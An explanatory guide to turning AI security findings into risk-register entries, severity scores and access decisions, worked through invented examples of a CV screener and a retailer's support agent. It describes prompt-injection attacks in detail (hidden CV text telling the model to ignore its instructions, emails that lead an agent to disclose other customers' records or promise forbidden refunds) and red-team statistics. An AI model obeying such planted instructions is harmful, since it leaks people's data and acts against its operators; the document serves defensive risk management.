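# Escalating AI security incidents into governance: risk registers, severity thresholds and approval gates for AI system access

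## What are findings, incidents, risk registers and approval gates?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems discover security weaknesses in them through deliberate test attacks, monitoring during use, and real attacks. The people who discover a weakness can seldom decide what happens next. For example, a tester may show that a customer-service chatbot reveals other customers' addresses, but have no power to take it offline or pay for the repair. Escalation means passing such a case to someone with more authority. For AI systems, the resulting decision is often about access: who may use the system, what the system itself may reach, and under which conditions.

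Most of these practices predate AI. Companies and public bodies have long kept a risk register, a maintained list of their risks that records each one's assessment, owner and status. Many also use approval gates, which are points that nobody may pass until a named authority has approved. In an enforced gate, software blocks anyone who lacks that approval. Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance includes *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The newer element is AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as reading mail, running code or changing records.

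### One weakness, four terms

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's software gives a language model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model does so, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads and thereby making the system follow an outsider's instructions.

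The vulnerability is that the model cannot separate the recruiter's instructions from the words in a CV. Quinn and colleagues define a vulnerability as a condition that enables a threat event to occur, and add that it does no harm until a threat exploits it.

Suppose the employer has a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. The team plants the hidden line in ten invented CVs, gets four of them approved, and writes down the date, the model version and the result. That record is a finding, which is a recorded result of a test or of monitoring that shows a specific weakness in a system. When a real applicant uses the same trick and gets an interview, the employer has an incident. The risk is the possibility that more applicants will do this, and that the employer will hire badly or pass over better people as a result. The UK Government's *AI Risk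 Management Toolkit* (2026) similarly defines risk as a potential future event that affects an organisation's objectives. Rejecting the one dishonest applicant deals with the incident but does not make it less likely that others will try the same trick.

The hidden text in the red team's ten CVs may be identical to the text in the applicant's one, but the red team had permission. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of an incident in US federal law, which is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", or that breaks or threatens to break a law or security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, counts an event as an incident only if harm, loss or a policy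 violation has already resulted. A hidden line that a filter catches before it reaches the model could therefore be an incident under the federal definition but not under the one in *FLARE-AI*. For escalation, a workable boundary is that harm, unauthorised access or unauthorised action has occurred or is under way, because somebody then has to act before the analysis is complete.

The term used for a problem can determine where a report is sent. When Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws, they found that OpenAI had one form for vulnerabilities and another for safety incidents. They use "flaw" as an umbrella term for problems, whether or not anyone meant harm and whether or not harm has happened. They give "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition, but safety engineers tend to use the first term and security professionals the second.

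### Severity and exposure

Severity is how bad an event is, or would be. Exposure combines a risk's likelihood with its impact, usually by multiplying them. Quinn and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented risk register. The theft of a PC from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, which gives an exposure of 7.5%. The organisation accepts this risk and spends nothing on it. A natural disaster that cuts customers' communications is less likely, at 0.4, but has an impact of 0.3, which gives an exposure of 12%. The organisation buys insurance against it for $125,000.

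Multiplying likelihood by impact can also rank a serious risk too low. The UK Government's toolkit scores each from 1 to 5. A catastrophe (impact 5) with a likelihood under 5% (likelihood 1) scores 5, while a fairly minor event (impact 2) that is likely (likelihood 4) scores 8. An organisation that sorted its register by this score alone would escalate the minor event before the catastrophe.

Incident responders work mainly with severity, because the event has already happened and its likelihood no longer matters. The owner of a risk register entry needs exposure, which combines likelihood and severity, because the event may never happen. Likelihood and severity can also change separately. For example, if the CV screener is given the power to send out job offers, an injection is no more likely to succeed but does much more damage when it does.

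### The path from detection to review

Quinn and colleagues divide the management of risk into six steps: understand the context, identify the risks, analyse them, rank them, respond, and monitor. A case that ends in a decision about access follows much the same course, with the handing upward and the grant or refusal of access made explicit. For the CV screener it might run like this:

1. Detect. The red team gets four invented CVs approved, or monitoring picks up an odd run of approvals.
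2. Record. Someone enters the risk in the register, with the finding as its evidence and a named owner.
3. Score. The owner and the security staff estimate likelihood and impact.
4. Escalate. If the case meets the escalation threshold, a condition stated in advance, it goes to someone with more authority. Nelson and colleagues point out that a standard method of calculating risk also helps an organisation set such conditions.
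5. Decide. The choices are to accept the risk, transfer part of it (to an insurer, for example), mitigate it or avoid it. Having a person read every CV before an invitation goes out would mitigate it; dropping the model from recruitment would avoid it.
6. Grant or refuse access. An administrator or a program creates or withholds the account, credential or permission. The technical term for creating it is provisioning.
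7. Review. The owner checks whether the risk is still within limits, and reopens the case when something changes.

The decision at step 5 compares residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) with risk tolerance (the measurable limit that leadership has agreed to accept). The tolerance has to be specific enough to test against. Quinn and colleagues contrast a general wish for email to be available most of the day with a tolerance of no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours.

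Incidents join this path out of order, because responders contain the damage before anyone scores the future risk. NIST used to treat incident response as a separate cycle, run by a separate team, with lessons drawn at the end. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and most were over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise sharing lessons as soon as anyone identifies them. A risk register updated only after the final incident report may be out of date for months.

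### Who takes part

The red team supplies evidence and normally makes no decisions about access. Incident responders verify that an incident has occurred, collect and analyse data, limit the damage and look for the cause. They may be employees, contractors or a cloud provider's own team. They may need leadership to decide whether to shut down or rebuild a critical service, and Nelson and colleagues expect an incident policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment.

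The risk owner is the named person accountable for keeping a risk within agreed limits. For the CV screener, that would more naturally be the head of recruitment than the engineer who built it, because the harm affects hiring. The engineer may still make the repair.

NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) describes layers of risk management that run from the single system to the whole enterprise (ERM is enterprise risk management, which handles all of an organisation's risks together). The security chief, often called the chief information security officer, sets security policy and priorities and hears from the owners of individual systems. A risk committee or council, usually alongside a chief risk officer, directs risk management across the enterprise and has to divide attention and money among cyber, financial and legal risks. It also identifies risks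 that the organisation may have to disclose. The board holds management to account and receives periodic progress reports.

NIST separates governance, which sets criteria and expectations, from management, which handles risks within them. A governing body that took over managing the risks would create a conflict, so a committee should decide how much risk an AI system may carry and leave the choice of filter to the people who run the system. The UK Government's toolkit adds an AI governance officer, who ideally leads a team of engineers, lawyers, security staff and people who know the business. Senior leaders set the risk tolerance that this team works to.

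### Three kinds of access

An approval for an AI system can concern three quite different things, and settling one of them leaves the others open.

An access decision sets which staff and customers may use the system, for which purposes and behind which safeguards. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its September 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests). The two differ only in their safeguards, so choosing which one a person may use in effect decides which safeguards apply to that person. Mythos is not generally available on the company's consumer site.

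An AI agent needs its own access to data and tools, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a payroll system. The decision to let an employee talk to the agent is separate from the decision to let the agent change salaries. David C argues that once a model can call tools, a prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools.

Staff at AI developers, and the agents they run, also use unreleased models, and may do so before testing is finished or the public safeguards are in place. Anthropic ran its tests of malicious use by agents without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Testers need this access to learn what the model will do, but it gives them a less restricted system than ordinary users will get. Some developers therefore apply capability thresholds to internal as well as public use. These are levels of model ability at which the developer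 has committed to stronger safeguards or to withholding the model.

### Why AI systems fit older processes badly

A tester can usually reproduce a conventional software flaw by repeating the same steps, and can repeat them after the repair to check that the flaw is gone. A language model commonly picks each next word with some randomness, so the same hidden line in the same CV may win approval on one try and fail on the next. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if it produced a harmful action and also met tests of concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts, and attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, an advantage that real attackers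 may lack. The rates also pool many different attacks, so they do not give the odds that any one attack will work twice. They do suggest that a team learns little from a handful of failed attacks.

Updates cause a different difficulty. The UK Government's toolkit warns that an AI system has no "final version" to validate against, and lists an update to the underlying model as a reason to reassess risks. An update can improve some behaviours and worsen others. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than its predecessor to suggest substitute methods of self-harm, but more likely to judge a user's health from photographs of their body. These are not security behaviours, but there is no obvious reason for security behaviours to be steadier. A more capable model is not necessarily safer, either. In the injection competition, resistance depended more on model family and training method than on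 capability.

A model's name may not be enough to identify the system that was tested. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rated 60% of the new model's responses appropriate when testers used the programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and 94% when they used the consumer site, which has one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some requests that the safeguards block, in place of Fable 5.1. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the version, the access channel and the user's location as well as the model, but most reporting systems have a structured field only for the model's name.

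An AI agent can do harm while using only the permissions it was given. This is a form of the "confused deputy" problem, long known in security, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. If a stranger's email tricks an agent into forwarding a confidential file, the agent has used access that its owner gave it for another purpose, and a log of permissions may show nothing wrong. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no firm internal line between instructions and data. Database engineers can prevent SQL injection, the comparable attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. Prompt injection may never have such a fix, so the risk stays on the register with an owner. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. For other systems,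 the article favours a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no more power over the company's files than the strangers have.

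## How does a red-team result become a risk-register entry?

A red team usually ends a test with a log of everything it tried and how the system responded. A risk register needs a short statement of what could go wrong, how bad it would be and who will deal with it. Turning the log into a register entry takes several judgements. Suppose a mail-order retailer has an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders in the customer database and writes replies. The retailer's red team emails the agent from a test customer's account, with instructions hidden in the text to make it disclose a second test customer's record. The attack succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts.

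### From attack log to finding

The log of those 40 attempts should contain each email, the agent's database queries, its reply and the system's settings. A finding summarizes the log as a claim that somebody else can check. Because a language model's replies vary, the finding is reproducible if the same emails, sent to the same version with the same settings, produce disclosures at roughly the same rate. The red team has to report the 34 failed attempts as well as the 6 successful ones, because six disclosures in 4,000 attempts would be a much lower rate.

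The red team also has to confirm that the disclosures are real, because language models sometimes make up plausible details, and a made-up address is a different fault from a leaked one. The team can usually check this by comparing each reply with the database and the query log.

Software can do part of this work. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a platform built by their company, Dreadnode, where an AI agent picks attacks, runs them and turns the logs into findings. Each finding contains a severity level, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, the attacking prompt and the reply, the attack method, tags from published lists of AI security risks, and a link to the full conversation. These fields provide evidence for a register entry but don't include an owner, response or status, so people still have to write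 the entry.

They also have to check the evidence. In a test of Meta's Llama Scout model, the platform ran 674 attacks in about three hours and produced 573 findings. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, which is 573 divided by 674. But the model complied fully in only 401 attacks and partly in 20, and refused the other 253. Unless some attacks produced more than one finding, at least 152 findings came from attacks that the model refused. The platform rated exactly 152 findings as low severity, so these may well be the same ones. Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can exaggerate severity or misclassify a reply, and their platform lets a person reclassify any finding and record the reason.

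### From findings to a risk

The 674 attacks on Llama Scout pursued only 68 goals, so many of the findings must describe different ways to cause the same harm. Copying every finding into a risk register would obscure the few decisions that someone has to make, so teams usually group findings that share a cause.

A fair test of whether findings belong in the same entry is whether a single repair would remove them all. Suppose the retailer's red team tried four wordings, and two of them produced all six disclosures. One posed as a courier's query, and the other hid the instruction in a quoted earlier message. Both worked because the agent can read any customer's record, whoever wrote the email. During the same test, the agent also promised a refund that company policy forbids. Restricting the agent's database access would stop the disclosures but not the refund promises, so the refund problem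 needs its own entry. Filtering out the two successful wordings would not repair the underlying problem, since a third wording might work just as well.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from SaferAI, suggests sorting red-team discoveries in stages, with a more thorough review as each one proves significant. For the early stages it mentions fishbone diagrams, which arrange the possible causes of an event along branches. Grouping discoveries should not hide risks that arise when they combine. For example, Quinn and colleagues note that a website outage and a help-desk outage may need a third entry for the case where both happen at once. At the retailer, someone who could extract another customer's order number and then talk the agent into a refund might steal money, a risk that an entry for either weakness alone would not cover.

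The next step is to describe the risk as a scenario. Quinn and colleagues say a cybersecurity scenario might include a threat source and its action, the weakness it exploits, the assets affected and the resulting harm. In their example, construction work cuts a fibre-optic cable that has no protective conduit, interrupting the link to a data centre and making the company's financial systems unavailable. They reject entries such as a general worry about floods, because nobody can analyse them without more information. "The support agent is vulnerable to prompt injection" is also too vague to analyse, because it leaves out the asset and the harm.

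Managers may also later remove a red-team result that someone pasted into the register unchanged. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) advises managers who combine registers to remove items that are really vulnerabilities, exploits or assessment findings, after discussing them with the register's owner.

### The register entry

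The sample template from Quinn and colleagues has twelve fields, and they expect organisations to add or drop some. The retailer adds four for facts that matter a great deal with an AI agent but have no obvious place in the template. The entry below is invented.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| ID | SUP-014 | NIST template |
| Priority | 1 in the support system's register | NIST template |
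| Risk description | An outsider hides instructions in an email to the support agent (threat). The agent cannot reliably tell instructions from customers' text and can read every customer record (weakness). It discloses another customer's name, address and orders (asset). The customer faces fraud, and the retailer faces complaints and possible fines (harm). | NIST template |
| Risk category | Access control | NIST template |
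| Likelihood | 4 of 5, provisional | NIST template |
| Impact | 4 of 5 | NIST template |
| Exposure | 16 of 25 | NIST template |
| Response type | Mitigate | NIST template |
| Response cost | £12,000, plus staff time for interim checks | NIST template |
| Response description | Limit database queries to the verified sender's own record. Until then, a person checks every reply that contains customer data. | NIST template |
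| Risk owner | Helen Marsh, head of customer service | NIST template |
| Status | Open. Interim checks began on 8 October 2026; permission change due 30 October. | NIST template |
| Model version | Supplier's release of 1 September 2026, with version 12 of the retailer's standing instructions | Added for AI |
| Attempts and successes | 6 disclosures in 40 emails, using four wordings, on 8 October 2026 | Added for AI |
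| Tools and permissions | Reads the support inbox, sends replies, reads all customer records; cannot change records | Added for AI |
| Retest trigger | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions; otherwise every 90 days | Added for AI |

The likelihood is provisional because the chance of a breach over a year depends on how many people try, as well as on the 15% success rate per email. The impact should include indirect losses, such as customers who leave after hearing of a breach. Quinn and colleagues warn that leaving these out understates the total impact and can lead to the wrong response.

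The model version and the record of attempts show what the assessment is based on. Most of the impact comes from the agent's permissions. The same attack would do far less damage if the agent could read only one order at a time. The retest trigger guards against the register going out of date when the system changes. If the supplier replaces the model in November, for example, the 6-in-40 result will describe a system that the retailer no longer runs.

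Helen Marsh owns the risk because her department decides how the agent serves customers and can take it offline. An engineer could act as risk manager, the template's term for someone who manages and monitors the chosen response. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues recommend recording both the role and the person, and checking regularly, perhaps monthly, that the owner is still the right one. They also suggest comparing the owner's skills with what the role requires. If the owner lacks some of those skills, the organisation can train them, hire someone or choose a different response. A backup owner can step in when the first is away, and NIST's sample register lists one for its ransomware risk.

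The interim checks began on the day of the test, before anyone had completed the entry. Quinn and colleagues say that organisations setting up a risk programme should deal with obvious problems without waiting for a finished register. A disclosure to a real outsider would have gone to incident responders instead.

### The risk detail record

Even this entry is long for a table that may have a hundred rows, so Quinn and colleagues allow for a separate, linked risk detail record. It can contain the full scenario and assessment, everyone involved in the decisions, the response plan and its progress, and the dates of the first report, the last assessment and the next one. It also documents the assumptions behind the scores so that a new owner doesn't have to guess them.

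The retailer's detail record would include the 40 emails, the replies, the query log, the system settings and the reasons for scoring the likelihood at 4. Keeping this material separate from the register also lets many people read the register without receiving a working attack.

Of the four AI fields, the model version and the retest trigger are better kept in the register itself than moved to the detail record, because someone scanning the register after a model update needs to see at once which assessments are out of date. The register can summarise the attempts and permissions and link to the full account.

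### Registers designed for AI

Campos and colleagues propose a register for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models. They want it continuously up to date and available to all employees. Their six suggested fields are:

- the risk owner;
- the risk level of the riskiest model, before and after safeguards;
- key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill;
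- the status of safeguards, with key control indicators that measure how well they work;
- a mapping that states which control level the developer must reach at each level of risk, and the residual risk it expects;
- an action plan with deadlines, responsibilities and resources.

The NIST template has no counterpart to this mapping. In an example that Campos and colleagues describe as fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a particular level of information security to keep the chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. The retailer could record a similar condition on a smaller scale, before anyone has a reason to argue about it. Its register entry might state that if the agent gains access to payment data, the database must refuse every query for another customer's record before the agent goes back into service.

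The numbers are the weakness, because linking test scores to real-world risk in this way remains difficult, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge. Their list also has no field for individual findings or for the cost of the response, so a developer would have to store the red team's evidence elsewhere. The list suits a company tracking a few very serious risks across several models better than one tracking dozens of ordinary weaknesses in a single product.

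The UK Government's toolkit for public bodies that use AI is less strict about format. It includes a workbook for recording risks, their assessment and their treatment, but a department may use its existing register if people can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners. The retailer's entry would meet that condition, but so would an entry with no model version or test evidence, even though the toolkit suggests reassessing risks after a model update. A department that keeps its existing register would do well to add at least those two fields.

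The toolkit's nine risk categories can help a security team find harms it might otherwise overlook. For example, a disclosed customer record is a matter of security, legal compliance, harm to people and, if customers have no way to complain, redress. Where a risk has several outcomes, the toolkit lets the team either weight them or use the highest impact score. Using the highest score is simpler and less likely to average away a serious harm. Departments are also encouraged to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the Government Digital Service, which could show that several departments have the same problem.

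### Do developers feed red-team results into their risk models?

For frontier developers, a red-team result may require more than a new register entry. Campos and colleagues ask developers to maintain risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and to revise them when red teaming finds something unforeseen. Their example is AI models that can read very long inputs. A developer might have assumed that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon only with knowledge from its training. If users can supply that knowledge themselves, the risk model is missing a route to harm, which adjusting its probability estimate would not fix.

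Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for such a commitment in the published safety frameworks of twelve developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They found it in none. Every developer scored 10% or below on this criterion, where 10% means that a document barely acknowledges the point. Scores for identifying risks in general were somewhat higher, with a median of 16% and a high of 32%, for OpenAI.

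These scores describe public documents, and a developer may well feed red-team results into its risk models without publicly committing to do so. Stelling and colleagues also did the scoring at SaferAI, using criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and three SaferAI researchers are authors of both papers. A low score therefore measures distance from one organisation's idea of good practice. Even so, because none of the twelve documents contains a commitment to use red-team results in risk models, outsiders have little basis for checking whether a serious result changed a developer's view of the risk.

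### What disappears when registers are combined

A large company may have a register for each system. Managers combine these into a register for each business unit or other organisation within the company, and then into one for the whole enterprise. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues divide the work into three phases:

1. Aggregation puts the entries in one place and gives each an identifier that leads back to its source, so that risk 1 from system A becomes A-1.
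2. Normalisation converts the entries to a common format.
3. Analysis merges similar risks, examines differences in how their owners treat them, and decides which ones go up to the next level.

Normalisation can remove the fields that the retailer added, because managers may drop columns they consider irrelevant to the higher register. A business-unit register would probably have no columns for model version or retest trigger, since the retailer's warehouse and website have neither. Managers may also combine likelihood and impact into a single exposure figure, so readers of the higher register cannot distinguish a likely minor incident from an unlikely severe one.

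Merging similar risks into one entry removes more detail. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues describe a manager who combines three similar risks of document theft. They insist that the merged description still state what kind of information is at stake, because losing health records and losing business plans have different consequences. One method for combining the scores takes the lowest estimate as the best case, the highest as the worst, and the average of the rest as the most likely. Suppose the likelihood of a customer-data leak is scored at 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 for five of the retailer's systems, with the support agent at 4. The combined entry would give 2 as the most likely value and 4 as the worst case, but it wouldn't show that the 4 came from the support agent.

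The responses can also conflict. If two system owners mitigate a risk and a third accepts it, managers can list the combined risk once for each response, with the number of owners who chose it, or list it once with both responses. Either way, they should find out why the owners differed.

At the top level, Quinn and colleagues replace the single impact column with separate ones for finance, reputation and mission, usually rated high, medium or low. The register has no column for the cost of the response, although that cost can inform the financial rating. Senior leaders select the most important risks from this register for a shorter enterprise risk profile. They might see SUP-014 described as "a security event exposes customer data", with high reputational impact. That is probably enough detail to set a budget, but not to decide whether the agent should have access to the database next week.

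When registers are combined, someone looking across ten systems may notice that they all depend on the same model and that one central repair would help all of them. But if each of the ten entries looks too minor to escalate, nobody above the individual systems will see the pattern. AI makes this more likely because one supplier's model can be behind many otherwise unrelated products. A shared tag for the model, kept at every level, would be a simple precaution.

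Quinn, Ivy and colleagues add two safeguards. Managers at any level should be able to read the original entries, and urgent events should go through incident response. Combined registers mainly share information after a response is in place, so a finding that needs a decision today should not wait until the registers are next combined.

### Accepting a risk

An organisation formally accepts a risk when it knows about the risk, judges it to be within its risk tolerance, and decides to do nothing further except monitor it. Quinn and colleagues and the UK Government's toolkit both apply this condition. The difficulty or cost of a repair is therefore not in itself a reason to accept a risk. If the residual risk exceeds that tolerance, the owner has to choose one of the other responses.

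Suppose the retailer's leadership accepts exposure of up to 6 for customer data. Helen Marsh then cannot accept SUP-014, which has an exposure of 16. Once the database refuses queries for other customers' records, she and the security staff might lower the likelihood to 1 and leave the impact at 4. The residual exposure would then be 4, which she could accept. She should record the date and her reason, and her acceptance should lapse if the retest trigger fires, because it applies only to a particular model with particular permissions.

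An accepted risk stays in the register. In NIST's sample, the accepted risk of a stolen PC still has the status "open". Quinn and colleagues want organisations to keep measuring such risks, since a risk that is within tolerance today may exceed it next year. For the support agent, the retailer could track how often the database refuses a query for someone else's record. A sudden rise would suggest that people are trying the attack, even though it no longer works.

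### Closing an entry

Quinn and colleagues set a stricter standard for archiving a risk, which removes it from active attention. The risk should no longer matter to the enterprise, because events have made it irrelevant, the organisation has changed direction, or data show that a safeguard has worked over time. They suggest reviewing entries for archiving once a year, and checking the archive for risks that have come back.

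A successful retest can miss an attack that still works occasionally. If the retailer had only added an email filter, and the red team then failed 40 times out of 40, the attack might still work 2% of the time, because a system with that failure rate would pass such a test about 45% of the time. The permission change is easier to verify because it doesn't depend on the model's behavior. Testers can use the agent's credentials to request other customers' records directly from the database and confirm that it rejects every request. The retailer could reasonably archive SUP-014 after several months of such rejections, or immediately if it withdrew the agent from service.

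A risk register needs to define "closed". NIST's sample register gives that status to an insured natural-disaster risk. Insurance does not prevent disasters, so "closed" presumably means that the response is complete, but a reader could easily think the risk has gone. The retailer can avoid this confusion by marking the permission change as complete on 30 October and keeping the risk open until the evidence supports archiving it. If the retailer later gives the agent a new tool that searches customer records by another route, the trigger in the archived entry should reopen the risk.

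## How is severity scored when an attack works only some of the time?

The retailer's support agent disclosed another customer's record in response to 6 of the red team's 40 test emails, or 15%. Most severity scales come from conventional software, where a flaw usually either works or doesn't, and few of them account for a partial success rate. An assessor has to work out what the 15% means before scoring it.

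### Success rates and repeated attempts

The best estimate of the success rate is 6 divided by 40, or 15% per email. Forty emails is a small sample, though, so the true rate could be well above or below that. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. Wilson's method, which works fairly well for small samples, uses this formula:

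(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of attempts (40) and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 7% to 29%.

Attackers rarely stop after one email. If each email succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k emails is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For ten emails at 15%, that is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. At the two ends of the interval it would be 52% and 97%, so an attacker who sends ten emails is more likely than not to succeed even at the low end.

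The retailer can reduce the number of attempts without changing the model. If it blocked each sender after two suspicious emails, an attacker using one address would have about a 28% chance of success. But the attacker can open more addresses, so the benefit depends on how hard that is.

### How many clean retests are enough?

Suppose the retailer adds an email filter, and the red team sends another 40 emails without causing a disclosure. If the true success rate were r, the chance of 40 failures in a row would be (1 − r)^40, which falls to 5% when r is 7.2%. The retest therefore rules out rates above about 7% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 5% or 6% could still have produced the same result. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit, giving 7.5% here.

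To show that the rate is below 1%, the team needs at least 299 clean attempts, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. The table gives the equivalent number for other rates and the risk that would remain if the true rate were exactly at the limit.

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean attempts needed | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.9% |
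| 5% | 59 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

A team that allows for one disclosure needs more attempts, 473 in total, to show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. It should choose the number in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good has more than a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1%.

Automated tools such as Dreadnode's red-teaming platform can make large retests practical. Smaller retests are useful too. If the filter had made no difference, the chance of all six disclosures falling in the first set of 40 emails rather than the second would be about 1.3%. The retailer could reasonably conclude from this that the filter helps, but not that it helps enough.

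### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, that no attempt influences another, and that the test emails resemble what an attacker would send. The support-agent results cast doubt on the first assumption, because two of the four wordings produced all six disclosures. If the team sent each wording ten times, those two succeeded in 6 of 20 emails, or 30%. An attacker who used only those wordings would have about a 97% chance of at least one disclosure in ten tries. The 30% is probably a little high, because the team identified the best wordings after seeing the results. New emails with the same two wordings would give a fairer estimate.

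Attempts can also be too similar, which makes the calculated interval too narrow. Forty emails that differ only in the customer's name provide less information than 40 different attacks.

A more serious problem is that real attackers learn from earlier attempts. If the agent refuses a request but mentions that it has found the order, the attacker can use that detail in the next email. The success rate then rises during the attack, so multiplying equal, independent chances gives the wrong overall probability. Similarly, 299 failures with a fixed set of emails put no limit on the success rate of a wording that nobody tried. In the public prompt-injection competition, participants who could see how each model responded successfully attacked every model.

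A red team can deal with this by running two kinds of test. A fixed set of emails gives a success rate that the retailer can compare between versions of the agent. Skilled testers who can change their approach give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do, and the team can report how many attempts or hours they needed for their first success. It is harder to calculate a confidence interval for that figure, but it is probably more important than the success rate for a system with access to every customer's record.

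### The likelihood-and-impact matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The retailer's entry scores 4 on each, so its exposure is 16 out of 25.

The matrix can score an attack that works only some of the time, but only after someone estimates how often attackers will try. Suppose the retailer expects one attacker a year to send ten emails, and its scale assigns a likelihood of 4 to anything between 50% and 90%. The estimated 80% chance of a disclosure scores 4, but the upper end of the interval, 97%, scores 5 and would raise the exposure to 20. A small chance difference in the test results could therefore have changed the score.

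Bands can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the retailer's likelihood band 3 covers 20% to 50% and its impact band 4 covers losses of £50,000 to £500,000. A risk with a 21% chance of costing £450,000 scores 3 × 4 = 12. Another, with an 85% chance of costing £60,000, scores 4 × 4 = 16. But the first risk has an average annual loss of £94,500, compared with £51,000 for the second.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. The errors are worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and Cox argued that a matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Security risks often follow this pattern, so the criticism applies with some force here.

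Defenders can reply that matrices are quick, need little data and still separate very large risks from very small ones. Cox recommended using them cautiously and explaining the judgments inside them. For the retailer, that would mean defining each band in percentages and pounds, and recording the estimate of ten emails a year beside the score. It should also avoid treating a score of 16 as reliably worse than a 12.

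### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity score for software flaws and runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, sets out the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes scores as low from 0.1, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0.

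Assessors begin with eleven base metrics. Five describe how an attacker exploits the flaw, and six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems the attack affects. Threat metrics then adjust the score for known exploits, and environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's defences and priorities. An organisation that leaves out these adjustments gets a score based on worst-case defaults.

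CVSS version 4.0 scores flaws with a lookup table rather than a single arithmetic formula. *CVSS::v4*, a software library that implements the standard, sorts the metrics into six groups. The table gives each combination of group values a score derived from expert comparisons, and the library lowers that score slightly if the flaw is milder than the worst one in its combination.

One reasonable assessment of the support-agent finding, treating the agent and its customer database as one system, is:

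| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker sends an email. |
| Attack complexity | Low | The successful wordings did not have to defeat a purpose-built defence. |
| Attack requirements | Present | The attack succeeds only occasionally. |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone can write to the support address. |
| User interaction | None | The agent reads and answers email by itself. |
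| Confidentiality | High | The agent can disclose any customer's record. |
| All other impacts | None | The agent cannot change records, and the test interrupted no service. |

These values give a score of 8.2, which is high. The success rate has to go under attack requirements, because FIRST excludes the number of attempts from attack complexity. Attack requirements are "present" when success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control. In a race condition, for example, two processes must happen to run in a certain order, so the attacker may have to try repeatedly. This is the nearest match for a language model's randomness, though not an exact one.

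The metric has only two values, so an attack that works 15% of the time and one that works 0.15% of the time would both score 8.2. An attack that always works would score 8.7, half a point more. The number of customers at risk does not affect the score, because FIRST leaves each organisation to assess that and financial losses through its own process.

Assessors can also disagree about the values. The red team obtained only one test record, so another assessor might rate the loss of confidentiality as low. That one change lowers the score from 8.2 to 6.3 and the severity from high to medium.

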